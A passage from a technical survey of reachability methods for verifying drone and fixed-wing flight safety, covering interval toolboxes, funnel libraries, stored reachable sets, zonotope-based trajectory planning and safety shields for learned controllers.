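Llanes and colleagues had to construct their decomposition function by hand from smaller parts. The software toolbox *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) automates this. It replaces every operation in the vehicle's equations, such as addition or a sine, with its interval version. This gives an inclusion function, which bounds the rates of change over any box of states. Evaluating it on the faces of the box produces the embedding system.

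The toolbox can also run many boxes at once on a graphics processor, which applies the same operation to large amounts of data in parallel. Harapanahalli and colleagues timed it on a model of a ground vehicle steered by a neural network. They divided the starting box into smaller ones and predicted each separately, using a desktop computer:

| Boxes | Ordinary processor (s) | Graphics processor (s) |
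|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| 16 | 0.143 | 0.021 |
| 256 | 1.44 | 0.049 |
| 1,296 | 11.1 | 0.198 |

The graphics processor is slower for a single box but 56 times faster for 1,296 boxes, averaging 0.15 ms per box.

Gould and colleagues used the toolbox to compare candidate commands during driving. Their planner generates 1,024 random command sequences and predicts a box for each sequence at each of 30 steps of 0.02 seconds. It then discards the sequences that might leave the track and chooses the best of the rest. It repeats this almost 60 times per second, which leaves about half a microsecond for each step of each sequence. With this planner, a palm-sized race car completed more than 35 laps without a collision.

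In simulation, the planner crashed in 26 of 540 runs, compared with 141 for a version that simulated each candidate once and ignored disturbances. In 25 of the 26 crashes, the car had started so close to the edge of the track that there was probably no safe command. Gould and colleagues suspect that the remaining crash happened because the planner has no backup. It can approve a command that is safe for the whole 0.6-second horizon but ends in a lead-to-fatal state.

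The planner ran on a desktop graphics processor that sent commands to the car by radio. A small drone could not carry such a computer, so the half-microsecond figure does not apply to onboard prediction.

The toolbox can also differentiate through a whole prediction. The derivatives show how a small change in a command would move the final limits, so an optimiser can search for commands that keep the box small. Harapanahalli and colleagues used this to swing a pendulum upright when the motor's torque was uncertain by 2%. The optimiser adjusted the torques and a feedback rule until the predicted box ended within 5 degrees of vertical. The optimisation took 2.6 seconds, after 148 seconds of setting up and compiling the program. This is too slow for most flight decisions but could help prepare a manoeuvre before take-off.

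Strictly, the guarantee covers only the exact solution of the embedding system. A computer approximates that solution in finite steps and rounds its numbers, and the toolbox does not bound the rounding errors. Gould and colleagues warn that inaccurate steps could cause the check to miss an unsafe command. A cautious designer would add a margin for both the stepping and rounding errors.

### Building the bounds from one short flight

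An embedding system needs equations with known limits on their errors. In *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Smooth Systems from Limited Data* (2020) and *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (2020), Djeumou and colleagues developed a way to obtain such limits when most of the equations are unknown. The method uses measurements of the state, its rate of change and the control input from a single short trajectory. It also needs a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how quickly an unknown function can change with the state.

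For example, suppose a drone measures a deceleration from drag of 0.4 m/s² at a speed of 2 m/s and 1.2 m/s² at 4 m/s. The designer knows that the deceleration changes by at most 0.5 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. At 3 m/s, the first measurement therefore limits the deceleration to between −0.1 and 0.9 m/s², and the second limits it to between 0.7 and 1.7 m/s². Both limits must hold, so the true value lies between 0.7 and 0.9 m/s².

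The limits are much wider at speeds far from the measured ones. At 6 m/s, the same measurements allow any value from 0.2 to 2.2 m/s². If each measurement may be wrong by up to 0.05 m/s², every range widens by that amount at both ends. A new measurement can only narrow the limits, so the model improves during flight without losing its guarantee.

Djeumou and colleagues can also include other knowledge, such as limits on the rates themselves, partly known equations, or the fact that one variable does not affect another. One of their examples is a unicycle, a simple vehicle that drives forward and turns. They set the Lipschitz bound for the effect of its heading to 1.1, which is slightly looser than necessary because the true effect never changes faster than 1.

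These limits are certain to hold if the Lipschitz bound is correct, whereas limits from a Gaussian process would hold only with high probability. A short flight cannot prove the bound correct, so the designer has to justify it from physics or extensive earlier tests. If the bound is too low, the predicted set may miss the true state, and if it is too high, the set may be too wide to use. Sudden changes, such as a stall or contact with the ground, may not have a useful bound.

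### When the box becomes useless

A decomposition function can satisfy every condition and still give limits that are too wide. For the sine of a roll angle, Llanes and colleagues used sin(φ) + φ − φ̂. If the angle lies between −0.1 and 0.1 radians, this formula gives a range of about −0.3 to 0.3, three times as wide as the true range. For angles between −90 and 90 degrees, sin(φ) alone would satisfy the conditions and give the exact range. The difference hardly mattered with the tiny disturbances in the flight test, but in strong wind it would affect every step of the prediction.

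A more elaborate inclusion function can give looser bounds. Harapanahalli and colleagues tested the expression (x₁ + x₂)² with both variables between −0.1 and 0.1. Replacing each operation with its interval version gave the exact range, 0 to 0.04. A method based on derivatives gave −0.08 to 0.08 and took almost twice as long. The derivative method often does better on other functions, so a designer has to try both on the vehicle's equations.

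Even an ideal decomposition produces a box, and a box cannot represent a link between variables. In the hover example, a drone further from its target also feels a stronger pull back towards it. The embedding system loses this link, because each corner's speed depends on the opposite corner's position. The real drone settles, but the box grows exponentially. The table compares the true spread of positions with the upright box and with a parallelogram whose sides turn and stretch with the drone's motion:

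| Time (s) | True spread (m) | Upright box (m) | Turning parallelogram (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 9.8 | 0.23 |

The parallelogram uses the method from *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2025). The method changes the directions of the faces during the prediction to cancel the linear part of the motion. Only the wind and any nonlinear effects then push the faces outwards. After five seconds, the parallelogram is about 40 times narrower than the upright box. After one second, it is wider than the box because it bounds the wind's effect along each of its directions separately. Turning the faces may not be worthwhile for a backup as short as the one in the quadrotor flight.

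Computing time depends heavily on the shape. For an oscillator with two variables, Harapanahalli and Coogan computed 500 steps of a turning polygon in 7.6 ms. An ellipsoid for a robot arm with four variables took 18.6 seconds for 1,000 steps, because the program had to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Both were numerical examples run on a desktop computer.

Another option is to keep the upright box but also bound combinations of its variables. Suppose the program computes that the sum of position and speed is at most 1.2. If the speed is at least 0.9, the position can be at most 0.3, even if the original box allowed 1. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) explains that the program has to make this comparison explicitly, since otherwise it discards the known link between the variables. Finding the tightest limits becomes burdensome as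 variables are added, so *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* (Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2025) compares only a sample of the possible combinations.

Splitting the starting box also tightens the prediction, and a graphics processor can compute the pieces in parallel, but their number grows quickly with the number of variables split. Cutting each of four variables into six parts gives the 1,296 boxes in the timing test, and cutting twelve that way would give more than two billion. Splitting also doesn't reduce the uncertainty that wind adds during the prediction. In the hover example, the drone's starting state is known exactly, so there is nothing to split, but the upright box still grows to 9.8 m.

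## Fixed-wing aircraft that look up stored reachable sets

A computer on the ground can take an hour to compute one reachable set and make it much tighter than one computed during flight. The tiled graph from Delft also stores predictions made before take-off, but it needs separate entries for every position and heading. A library of manoeuvres needs far fewer entries, because an aircraft responds to its controls the same way at every position and heading. The onboard computer can shift and rotate a stored set to match the aircraft's position and heading, then compare it with the obstacles.

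### Moving a stored set to the aircraft

Suppose engineers computed a set for an aircraft that starts at the origin and flies along the x-axis. If the aircraft is now at (p, q) with heading ψ, measured anticlockwise from the x-axis, each stored position (x, y) moves to

(p + x cos ψ − y sin ψ, q + x sin ψ + y cos ψ).

Every heading in the set increases by ψ, and the speeds stay the same. For example, the stored set for a gentle left turn might cover positions 18 to 22 m ahead and 4 to 6 m to the left. For an aircraft at (100, 50) with a heading of 90 degrees, the centre of this set moves from (20, 5) to (95, 70), and the set covers x from 94 to 96 m and y from 68 to 72 m.

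Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations* that a set moved in this way still contains every reachable state. The proof requires that moving the aircraft and its waypoints does not change how the aircraft flies relative to them, and that the aircraft's current state lies inside the moved starting set. For instance, a set computed for speeds of 14 to 16 m/s does not cover an aircraft flying at 17 m/s. Reusing sets cut computing time by up to 66% when Sibai and colleagues verified groups of simulated vehicles, including fixed-wing aircraft.

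Wind can break the symmetry if the engineers allowed only for gusts along one axis. The computer may then shift the set but not rotate it. Gust limits that are the same in every direction still hold after a rotation.

For each candidate command, the computer only has to test whether the stored set intersects an obstacle, without simulating the aircraft. It can convert the obstacles to the aircraft's own coordinates once and reuse the result for every manoeuvre. If each stored set consists of ten convex pieces and the sensors report eight obstacles, one candidate takes 80 intersection tests, and a library of 40 takes 3,200. The number of tests does not depend on how many state variables the model has, because before the flight engineers can reduce each set to the positions it covers.

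### What a funnel guarantees

*Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (Majumdar and Tedrake, 2016) stores a funnel for each manoeuvre. A funnel is a tube around a planned trajectory, and its size and shape can change along the way. If the aircraft starts inside the first cross-section (the inlet) and disturbances stay within known limits, a feedback controller keeps it inside the funnel through to the last cross-section (the outlet).

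At time t, the funnel contains all deviations x̄ from the planned state for which

V(t, x̄) ≤ ρ(t).

V is a function that increases with the deviation, and ρ sets the size of the funnel. If V is quadratic, each cross-section is an ellipsoid. The aircraft cannot leave if, at every point where V = ρ and for every permitted disturbance,

dV/dt < dρ/dt.

A state on the edge of the funnel therefore moves outwards more slowly than the edge itself. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function, after the mathematician who introduced this way of proving that a system stays close to a chosen state.

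### Checking the edge with sums of squares

The edge contains infinitely many states, so a program cannot test them one by one. Sum-of-squares optimisation proves the condition for all of them by rewriting a polynomial as a sum of squares, which can never be negative.

Suppose an aircraft's altitude error e changes at the rate −e + w, where −e is the controller's correction and w is a vertical gust of up to 0.5 m/s. To test whether the error stays within 0.6 m, set V = e² and ρ = 0.36. V changes at the rate 2e(−e + w), so the program has to show that 2e² − 2ew is positive whenever e² = 0.36 and w² ≤ 0.25. It can rewrite the expression as

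2e² − 2ew = (e − w)² + 0.11 + (e² − 0.36) + (0.25 − w²).

The first term is a square, so it is never negative. The first bracket after 0.11 is zero on the edge, and the last bracket is never negative for a permitted gust. The left side is therefore at least 0.11, so an error that starts within 0.6 m stays within 0.6 m.

For a real manoeuvre, the program multiplies the two brackets by unknown polynomials and searches for coefficients that make the remainder a sum of squares. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of matrix optimisation problem for which efficient algorithms exist. Some polynomials are never negative and yet are not sums of squares (Jaffar, 2026, *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming*), so a failed search does not prove that a funnel is invalid.

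The program also has to find V, preferably one that gives a narrow funnel. Because V and the unknown multipliers appear multiplied together, the program keeps V fixed while it improves the multipliers, then keeps the multipliers fixed while it looks for a V that gives a smaller funnel, and repeats. No round makes the funnel larger, but the search may stop before it finds the smallest one.

The matrices grow quickly with the number of state variables. For a polynomial of degree four, the main matrix has 15 rows with four variables and 91 rows with twelve. Majumdar and Tedrake took 5 to 10 minutes to compute each funnel for a ground vehicle with four variables, and 20 to 25 minutes for a quadrotor with twelve. A funnel for a real aeroplane, also with twelve variables, took about an hour.

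Two approximations weaken the proof. The method only works with polynomial equations, so Majumdar and Tedrake replaced the aircraft's dynamics with third-degree polynomials around each trajectory. They also checked the edge condition at only 10 to 15 moments per manoeuvre. Jaffar tested 39,000 edge states per funnel against the exact equations of a simulated unicycle and found no violations. This is encouraging, but a unicycle has much simpler dynamics than an aircraft near a stall.

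### Chaining and choosing funnels

An aircraft can fly one funnel after another if the outlet of the first lies inside the inlet of the second. The computer can shift the second funnel to wherever the aircraft ends up, so this comparison only involves variables other than position, such as speed, bank angle and rotation rates. For example, if the first manoeuvre can end with a bank angle anywhere between −5 and 5 degrees, the inlet of the next must cover at least that range.

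Majumdar and Tedrake compare every pair of funnels before take-off and store in a graph which funnels can follow which. Jaffar avoids these comparisons by requiring every outlet to fit inside a standard ellipsoid and every inlet to contain it. Any two funnels whose planned trajectories meet can then be joined. Jaffar and Otte use a graph of precomputed funnels to change the planned chain when obstacles move.

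During flight, the planner checks the permitted funnels in order of preference and takes the first one that contains the aircraft's state and avoids all obstacles. If a funnel touches an obstacle, the planner tries to shift it sideways or vertically. The aircraft does not have to be at the centre of the inlet, so a wide inlet leaves some room to shift the funnel. Finding the shift is a small optimisation problem with at most three unknowns, one for each direction.

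For the simulated ground vehicle, the planner could evaluate all 20 funnels about 50 times per second on a desktop computer, which is about 1 ms per funnel. Majumdar and Tedrake do not report a selection time for the aeroplane. At the same rate, its library of 40 funnels would take about 40 ms, during which an aeroplane flying at 5 m/s covers about 20 cm.

### Flights among poles and a hoop

The real aeroplane weighed 76.6 g and had a wingspan of 44 cm. Cameras in the room measured its position, and a computer on the ground chose the funnel and sent commands by radio. In the first test, the aeroplane flew the same manoeuvre 30 times from slightly different starting states and stayed inside the funnel every time. With only 30 flights, the true rate of leaving the funnel could still be almost 10% at 95% confidence. The funnel allowed for differences in the launch but not for wind or model errors.

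*Dense Fixed-Wing Swarming using Receding-Horizon NMPC* (2025) replaces a certificate with a statistical limit, which gets tighter with more trials. From 1,031 simulated trials with one aircraft, it derives a limit of 5.2% on the probability that the aircraft leaves the tube. The observed rate over 3,799 trials was 0.026%, so the limit was valid but very cautious.

Majumdar and Tedrake then built the library of 40 manoeuvres, using the aeroplane's left-right symmetry to halve the computation. They flew the aeroplane through 15 arrangements of poles, some with a hoop 90 cm wide that left 23 cm on either side. About 35% of the gaps between obstacles were narrower than the wingspan. The planner received the obstacle positions only after launch. Without the small shifts, it would have found no safe funnel through the hoop.

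The aeroplane got through 14 of the 15 courses and clipped a pole in the other, where the planner had chosen an aggressive manoeuvre that pushed the control surfaces to their limits. Majumdar and Tedrake had left these limits out of the funnel calculation to save time, so the funnel was not valid for this manoeuvre. The method can include the limits, but someone has to identify which manoeuvres need them.

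The room was too small for a second manoeuvre, so these flights did not test chaining. If the planner found no safe funnel, it switched off the propeller and let the aeroplane glide towards a safety net. This happened a few times, usually after a faulty launch, and Majumdar and Tedrake repeated those flights. An aeroplane outdoors would need a funnel for its backup manoeuvre too, because a glide into a net is not certified.

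### Predicting a Talon's path from its recent turns

A funnel library works only if the aircraft's current manoeuvre is known. *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Vehicle Models Using Bayesian Estimation and Reachability Analysis* (Chou, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2020) describes a monitor that predicts collisions without this information. The monitor estimates the aircraft's turn rate from its recent positions and velocities, then looks up the matching reachable sets.

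It uses the coordinated-turn model, in which an aircraft flies along a horizontal arc at a constant speed v and turn rate Ω. For an aircraft that starts at the origin and flies along the x-axis, the position after t seconds is

x = v sin(Ωt)/Ω, y = v(1 − cos(Ωt))/Ω.

An aircraft flying at 15 m/s and turning left at 0.2 radians per second is 29.2 m ahead and 5.9 m to the left of its starting point after two seconds. The stored sets allow for speed and turn rate varying within limits at every step.

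The monitor assigns a probability to each turn rate on a list. When a new measurement arrives, it multiplies each probability by how likely the measurement is at that turn rate, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a left turn, straight flight and a right turn start out equally likely, a measurement might change their probabilities to 80%, 15% and 5%. Before the next measurement, the monitor averages these with a uniform distribution, using weights of 70% and 30%, which gives 66%, 20.5% and 13.5%. This keeps the monitor from ruling out a turn that the aircraft has not started yet.

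To estimate the risk of a collision, the monitor adds the probabilities of all turn rates whose stored sets touch the obstacle. If only the sets for the left turn and straight flight touch it, the result is 80% + 15% = 95%. The estimate tends to be too high, because a set counts in full even if only a corner touches the obstacle. However, the true risk can still be higher than the estimate, because the sets cover measurement errors and disturbances only up to a chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

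Chou and colleagues stored 5,600 sets for each horizon. They divided speeds up to 30 m/s into intervals of 0.1 m/s and combined them with the possible turn rates. Without the shift, covering one square kilometre in 20 cm squares would require 25 million times as many sets. Each calculation took 1 to 13.7 seconds, depending on the horizon and precision, and the whole job took less than four hours on 25 processor cores.

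### Warnings two, four and six seconds ahead

The test used recorded data from a Talon, a small uncrewed aircraft, with imaginary 5 m by 5 m obstacles on or beside its path. Chou and colleagues compared the stored sets with a sampling method that runs 100 random simulations for each turn rate and checks whether any hit the obstacle. Both methods raised an alarm at a collision probability of 95%. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for straight flight and the second is for turns.

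| Result | 2 s ahead | 4 s ahead | 6 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions detected, stored sets | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Collisions detected, sampling | 69%, 42% | 10%, 11% | 3%, 5% |
| Correctly safe at 20 m, stored sets | 100%, 100% | 66%, 42% | 0%, 0% |
| Correctly safe at 50 m, stored sets | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 1% |
| Correctly safe at 100 m, stored sets | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 80% |

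The stored sets missed no collision, but nearly every obstacle within 50 m triggered a six-second warning, so those warnings were not very informative. The model lets the turn rate change by 0.045 radians per second in every 0.4-second step. An aircraft flying straight could therefore point about 10 degrees off course after two seconds and more than 100 degrees off after six. If two seconds are enough to avoid the obstacle, a controller could prepare at the six-second warning and intervene only at the two-second one.

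The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling because, with a 95% threshold, the monitor raises an alarm only if the simulations hit a 5 m square for almost every likely turn rate. A lower threshold would probably have detected more collisions, but with more false alarms. A safety check would need a much lower threshold, since few operators would accept an action with a 90% risk of collision.

The 200 test flight segments also provide less evidence than 200 independent ones would, because many of them must overlap. Chou and colleagues used segments of about 14 seconds each, roughly 2,800 seconds in total, but the recording covers only 800 seconds.

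Looking up the stored sets and calculating the probability took about 0.10 seconds for all three horizons. Sampling took 0.41 seconds for the shortest horizon and 0.53 seconds for the longest. New measurements arrived every 0.4 seconds, so only the lookup method was fast enough to keep up. Both programs ran in Matlab on a laptop after the flight, so these times do not show how fast the monitor would run on board.

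### When the library does not fit the flight

A planner can only check the manoeuvres in its library, so it may find no way through a gap even though a slightly different turn would fit. For their simulated quadrotor, Majumdar and Tedrake calculated how far apart obstacles must be for at least one funnel always to fit between them. If f is the largest half-width of a funnel, including the vehicle, and δ is the sideways distance between the ends of neighbouring manoeuvres, the gap must be wider than 2f + δ. With f = 0.3 m and δ = 0.1 m, this is 0.7 m. Adding manoeuvres reduces δ but makes the library slower to search. A single set for a continuous family of trajectories would avoid this trade-off.

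A small library needs little memory. Forty funnels, each with ten twelve-dimensional ellipsoids, occupy about 250 kB. But each condition that engineers add multiplies the number of sets. Five payload weights, five wind strengths and five air densities would increase the Talon's 5,600 sets to 700,000. Computing them at the same speed would take up to three weeks instead of four hours.

Engineers can store fewer sets if each covers a wider range of conditions, but wider sets trigger more false alarms. *SceneChecker* (2020) describes this kind of extra over-approximation as a drawback of CacheReach, Sibai and colleagues' program for storing and reusing sets.

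Wind above the assumed limit can invalidate all the funnels at once, because they all rely on that limit. In the altitude example, a gust of 0.7 m/s would push an aircraft at the 0.6 m edge outwards at 0.1 m/s. Majumdar and Tedrake's planner chooses another funnel if it finds that the aircraft has left its current one, but the new funnel may fail too.

Damage has a similar effect. *Guaranteed Reachability for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2019) notes that a pilot may not have a correct flight model after severe damage, such as losing a wing. The Talon's sets may tolerate minor damage better than funnels, because they describe possible arcs and do not depend on a particular controller. They remain usable as long as the aircraft's speed and turn rate change no faster than the model allows.

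Computing new funnels during flight could solve this problem if the computer is fast enough. *Robust Data-Driven Control for Nonlinear Systems Using their Digital Twins* (2025) uses data to design a new funnel at the start of each flight segment. It searches only over ellipsoids and linear controllers, which makes the optimisation problem convex, so there is no need to alternate between V and the multipliers.

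## One reachable set for many quadrotor trajectories

Reachability-based trajectory design (RTD) replaces a library of separate funnels with one reachable set for a continuous family of plans. A few numerical parameters describe each plan. During flight, the computer fixes the parameters for one plan and extracts the part of the set that belongs to that plan.

In a technical report, Kousik, Holmes and Vasudevan (2019) extended RTD from ground robots to a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. They note that earlier zonotope methods computed a new reachable set each time the vehicle planned, which can be too slow for a model of this size.

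### Describing a plan by its peak velocity

Along each axis, a plan starts with the drone's current speed v and acceleration a, reaches a chosen peak speed k after one second, and brings the drone to rest after three seconds. Polynomials in time connect these points. The drone's motion determines v and a, so the planner chooses only the three values of k, one each for forward, sideways and vertical motion. Every plan ends in a hover, so the drone can finish its current plan as a backup.

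Integrating the polynomials gives the distance covered along one axis:

- after one second: 0.5v + 0.5k + a/12
- after three seconds: 0.5v + 1.5k + a/12

For example, a drone flying at a steady 2 m/s with a chosen peak speed of 4 m/s travels 3 m in the first second and 7 m in total before it stops. At any moment, the distance is a sum of terms, each proportional to one parameter. A zonotope can represent such a sum exactly.

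### Adding and transforming zonotopes

A zonotope is a symmetric shape that a computer stores as a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_p, its generators. It consists of all points

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_p g_p, with every factor βᵢ between −1 and 1.

In two dimensions, the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) around the origin give a square with sides of length 2. A third generator, (1, 1), stretches the square diagonally into a hexagon with corners at (2, 2) and (−2, −2).

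Two operations are especially cheap:

- **Linear map:** to multiply every point by a matrix M, the program multiplies the centre and each generator by M.
- **Sum:** to add every point of one zonotope to every point of another, the program adds the two centres and joins the two lists of generators.

Both results are exact. In Moore's example of the turning square, the program rotates two generators, so the square keeps its size, with no wrapping effect. But every sum adds generators to the list, so in a long prediction the program eventually has to replace some of them with a slightly larger box.

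### Extracting the set for one plan

Kousik and colleagues treat the parameters as extra state variables that never change. Three position coordinates, nine parameters and time make 13 variables. Before flight, the reachability toolbox CORA computes one zonotope for each short interval of the three seconds. Each zonotope covers all positions and all parameters together.

A single axis is enough to show the extraction. Suppose that the initial acceleration is zero and that v and k can each lie between −5 and 5 m/s. After one second, the zonotope for (position, v, k) has its centre at the origin and two generators:

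g₁ = (2.5, 5, 0) and g₂ = (2.5, 0, 5).

In the first generator, an extra 5 m/s of initial speed takes the drone 2.5 m further. If the parameters are not fixed, the set covers every position from −5 to 5 m, which is far too wide for a collision check. If v is 2 m/s and k is 4 m/s, the second and third entries require β₁ = 0.4 and β₂ = 0.8. The position is then 2.5 × 0.4 + 2.5 × 0.8 = 3 m, which matches the formula.

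This step, known as slicing, takes a few multiplications and no simulation. The real zonotopes also have generators that do not depend on the parameters. These generators cover motion within the time interval and errors in the calculation. Slicing leaves them in place, so the result is a small set rather than a single point.

### Turning obstacles into forbidden velocities

The planner has 0.75 seconds to find each new plan. It works as follows:

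1. It predicts the drone's state at the end of those 0.75 seconds and reads v and a from the prediction.
2. It enlarges each zonotope by the tracking error, which is the distance between the drone and its plan, and by the size of the drone's body.
3. For every obstacle and every time interval, it calculates which peak velocities would bring the drone into contact with the obstacle. These velocities form a box.
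4. It generates about 10,000 peak velocities and discards those that lie in a forbidden box or break the limits on speed and acceleration. From the rest, it takes the one that best serves the task, such as reaching a waypoint.
5. If it finds no plan in time, the drone continues its previous plan, which ends in a hover.

Suppose a drone flies straight ahead at 2 m/s towards a pillar that is 1 m wide and extends from 3.5 to 4.5 m ahead. The drone's body reaches 0.27 m from its centre, and the tracking error is up to 0.1 m. The centre must therefore stay out of a zone that extends from 3.13 to 4.87 m ahead and 0.87 m to either side of the drone's path. The table shows which peak speeds would put the centre in this zone at four moments.

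| Time (s) | Distance ahead (m) | Forbidden speed ahead (m/s) | Forbidden speed sideways (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0.50k | 4.26 to 5 | −1.74 to 1.74 |
| 1.5 | 1 + 0.97k | 2.19 to 3.98 | −0.89 to 0.89 |
| 2 | 1 + 1.31k | 1.62 to 2.95 | −0.66 to 0.66 |
| 3 | 1 + 1.50k | 1.42 to 2.58 | −0.58 to 0.58 |

The drone hits the pillar only if both of its peak speeds fall within the ranges for the same moment, whether that moment has its own row or lies between two rows. It can safely fly straight ahead with a peak speed of 1.4 m/s, because it then stops at 3.1 m. It can also safely choose peak speeds of 4 m/s ahead and 2 m/s sideways, because it is already 1.07 m to the side when it comes level with the zone, just after one second.

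The published formula swaps the minimum and maximum when limiting each box to the permitted speeds. As printed, it would rule out every speed along an axis if any one of them were dangerous. The table uses the corrected formula.

### Five hundred simulated worlds

Kousik and colleagues simulated flights at up to 5 m/s through 500 random worlds, each 80 by 20 by 10 m with 120 box-shaped obstacles. The drone could detect obstacles within 12 m. Checking the 10,000 samples took 50 to 150 ms, or 5 to 15 microseconds for each three-second plan. This excludes the time to add the tracking error and calculate the boxes, but the whole procedure had to fit into 0.75 seconds.

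The drone never crashed in 500 flights, but the true crash rate in such worlds could still be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence. The drone reached its goal in 84.8% of the worlds when the planner used a fixed tracking error of 0.1 m, and in 91.2% when the error depended on the plan. Because 0.1 m was the largest error for any plan, applying it to every plan lowered the success rate by 6.4 percentage points. Some worlds may have had no route to the goal, and Kousik and colleagues deliberately placed waypoints that led the drone into dead ends.

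The 12 m sensor range that Kousik and colleagues consider sufficient may be too short at top speed. They require the range to exceed the length of the longest plan plus the distance flown during planning. A drone that holds 5 m/s for one second and then brakes for two covers 10 m, and it can fly another 3.75 m while the computer plans, so it would need a range of more than 13.75 m.

### Correcting a learning controller

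*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of set to supervise reinforcement learning. Once per second, the learning controller proposes a peak velocity rather than commanding the motors, and RTS checks the resulting plan. If the plan is unsafe, RTS samples other velocities and takes the safe one closest to the proposal. If it finds none, the drone continues its previous plan.

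The controller can learn from an unsafe proposal even though the drone never flies it. RTS stores the proposal with the reward for the plan that replaced it. RTS also returns the size of the correction, which the designer can subtract from the reward as a penalty.

To check many samples quickly, RTS enlarges the obstacle instead of the plan. Slicing leaves a point and a few generators that do not depend on the parameters. RTS adds these generators to the obstacle once, then tests whether each sample's point lies inside the enlarged obstacle. Shao and colleagues also enclose the drone's body and tracking error in a single rotated box. This box fits more tightly than Kousik and colleagues' fixed cube, which must contain the drone at every possible tilt.

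In simulation, the drone had to fly through a 100 m tunnel with randomly placed obstacles. Each learning controller trained for 2,000 flights, and every method was then tested on 500.

| Controller | Reached goal | Stopped safely | Collided | Average planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with RTS | 83.4% | 16.6% | 0% | 0.22 s |
| Learned, with RTS and a fixed list of velocities | 71.8% | 28.2% | 0% | 0.18 s |
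| RTD with a hand-tuned planner | 76.2% | 23.8% | 0% | 0.22 s |
| Learned, without RTS | 0% | 0% | 100% | under 0.01 ms |

The average planning times are well within the one-second decision period. If planning took longer than that, the drone would continue its previous plan, so the delay would not endanger it.

The comparison with the unprotected controller is less informative than it looks, because that controller lost reward for as long as it flew and so learned to end each flight quickly by crashing. A better reward might have given a much lower collision rate. RTD with the hand-tuned planner is a fairer comparison because it also flies only plans that pass a reachability check. The protected learned controller reached the goal 7 percentage points more often than RTD with the hand-tuned planner, which is more than chance would explain.

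The learned controller's contribution to this success is harder to judge. RTS intervened in 90.6% of the planning steps in the tunnel, compared with 3.3% in a test with a simulated car, so the drone mostly flew at velocities that RTS had chosen as the nearest safe alternative. Replacing the controller's proposals with random ones and letting RTS correct them would show how much the learning helped.

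### When the effects of two commands multiply

RTD works with ordinary zonotopes because its simplified plans contain no products of parameters. A drone's full dynamics do. Suppose that a drone flies for one second at a speed of 4 + α₁ m/s, on a heading of 0.2α₂ radians, where α₁ and α₂ lie between −1 and 1. For such small angles, its sideways position is roughly speed times heading:

(4 + α₁) × 0.2α₂ = 0.8α₂ + 0.2α₁α₂.

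An ordinary zonotope cannot represent the product α₁α₂ and has to replace it with an independent factor between −1 and 1. At the lowest speed and the largest heading, the drone is 0.6 m to the side, but the zonotope gives a range from 0.6 to 1.0 m for the same command.

A polynomial zonotope keeps the product. It consists of all points

c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ ⋯ α_p^E_pᵢ) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼhⱼ,

where the exponents E are whole numbers and every α and β lies between −1 and 1. The factors α represent the command, so the computer can fix them to extract the set for one command. The factors β represent wind, measurement error and calculation error, which no command can choose. A command is safe only if it avoids the obstacles for every value of β.

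*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) builds a safety shield on these sets. The shield replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one, which it finds by optimisation rather than sampling. A drone is clear of a box if it is beyond at least one of the box's faces, so the optimisation has to select a face for every possible collision. The number of combinations can grow quickly, which makes the worst case slow.

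This choice does not arise when the safe commands form a convex region, as they did for a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. There, the optimisation took 4 ms on average, and the shield replanned every 20 ms. A harder version of the problem, on a real one-tenth-scale race car, took 140 ms on average.

On the planar quadrotor, a controller trained with the shield never left the permitted region and settled on a strategy after 400,000 steps. A controller trained instead with a penalty for leaving the region needed two million steps and still broke the limits afterwards. But the shield predicted only half a second ahead and did not require the drone to stop at the end, so it could still have approved a command that led to a state from which a later violation was unavoidable.

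### What a smaller correction shows

Kochdumper and colleagues compared their shield with RTS by testing Shao and colleagues' trained drone controller in 100 random tunnels. Both shields intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 steps. On average, RTS changed the proposed velocity by 1.22 m/s and the new shield changed it by 1.13 m/s, 7% less.

A smaller correction keeps the drone's motion closer to what the controller proposed. Kochdumper and colleagues argue that this raises the chances of completing the task, but they do not report how many flights reached the goal. The nearest safe velocity is also not always the most useful. If a controller steers towards a dead end, a small correction may let the drone continue into it, while a larger one might take it around. The difference in correction size also does not show that either shield is safer, because both accept only plans that pass their checks.

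Polynomial zonotopes probably did not cause the difference. In this test, the new shield and RTS used the same simplified plans, in which no parameters multiply each other. Kochdumper and colleagues also enclosed the polynomial zonotopes in ordinary zonotopes to speed up the optimisation. Both shields intervened the same number of times, which suggests that they rejected the same proposals.

The difference more likely comes from how each shield searches for a replacement. If 10,000 samples are spread evenly over velocities up to 5 m/s and the edge of the safe region is roughly flat, the nearest safe sample is about 0.1 m/s further from the proposal than the nearest safe velocity is. The measured difference was 0.09 m/s. More samples would narrow the gap but take longer to check. Kochdumper and colleagues report no computing time for the tunnel test, so the test does not show whether optimisation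 or adding samples is the faster way to get a smaller correction.

### Zonotopes on small real drones

*Zonotopes in robust drone flight control* (Delansnay, 2025) makes ordinary zonotopes usable in another way, with an inner controller that measures the drone's accelerations and cancels most of the nonlinear effects. The drone then responds to commands almost like a linear system, and zonotopes can follow a linear system exactly. Delansnay uses them to find a safe flight envelope, a set of states that the drone can both reach and return from. SHERPA places the same requirement on each action.

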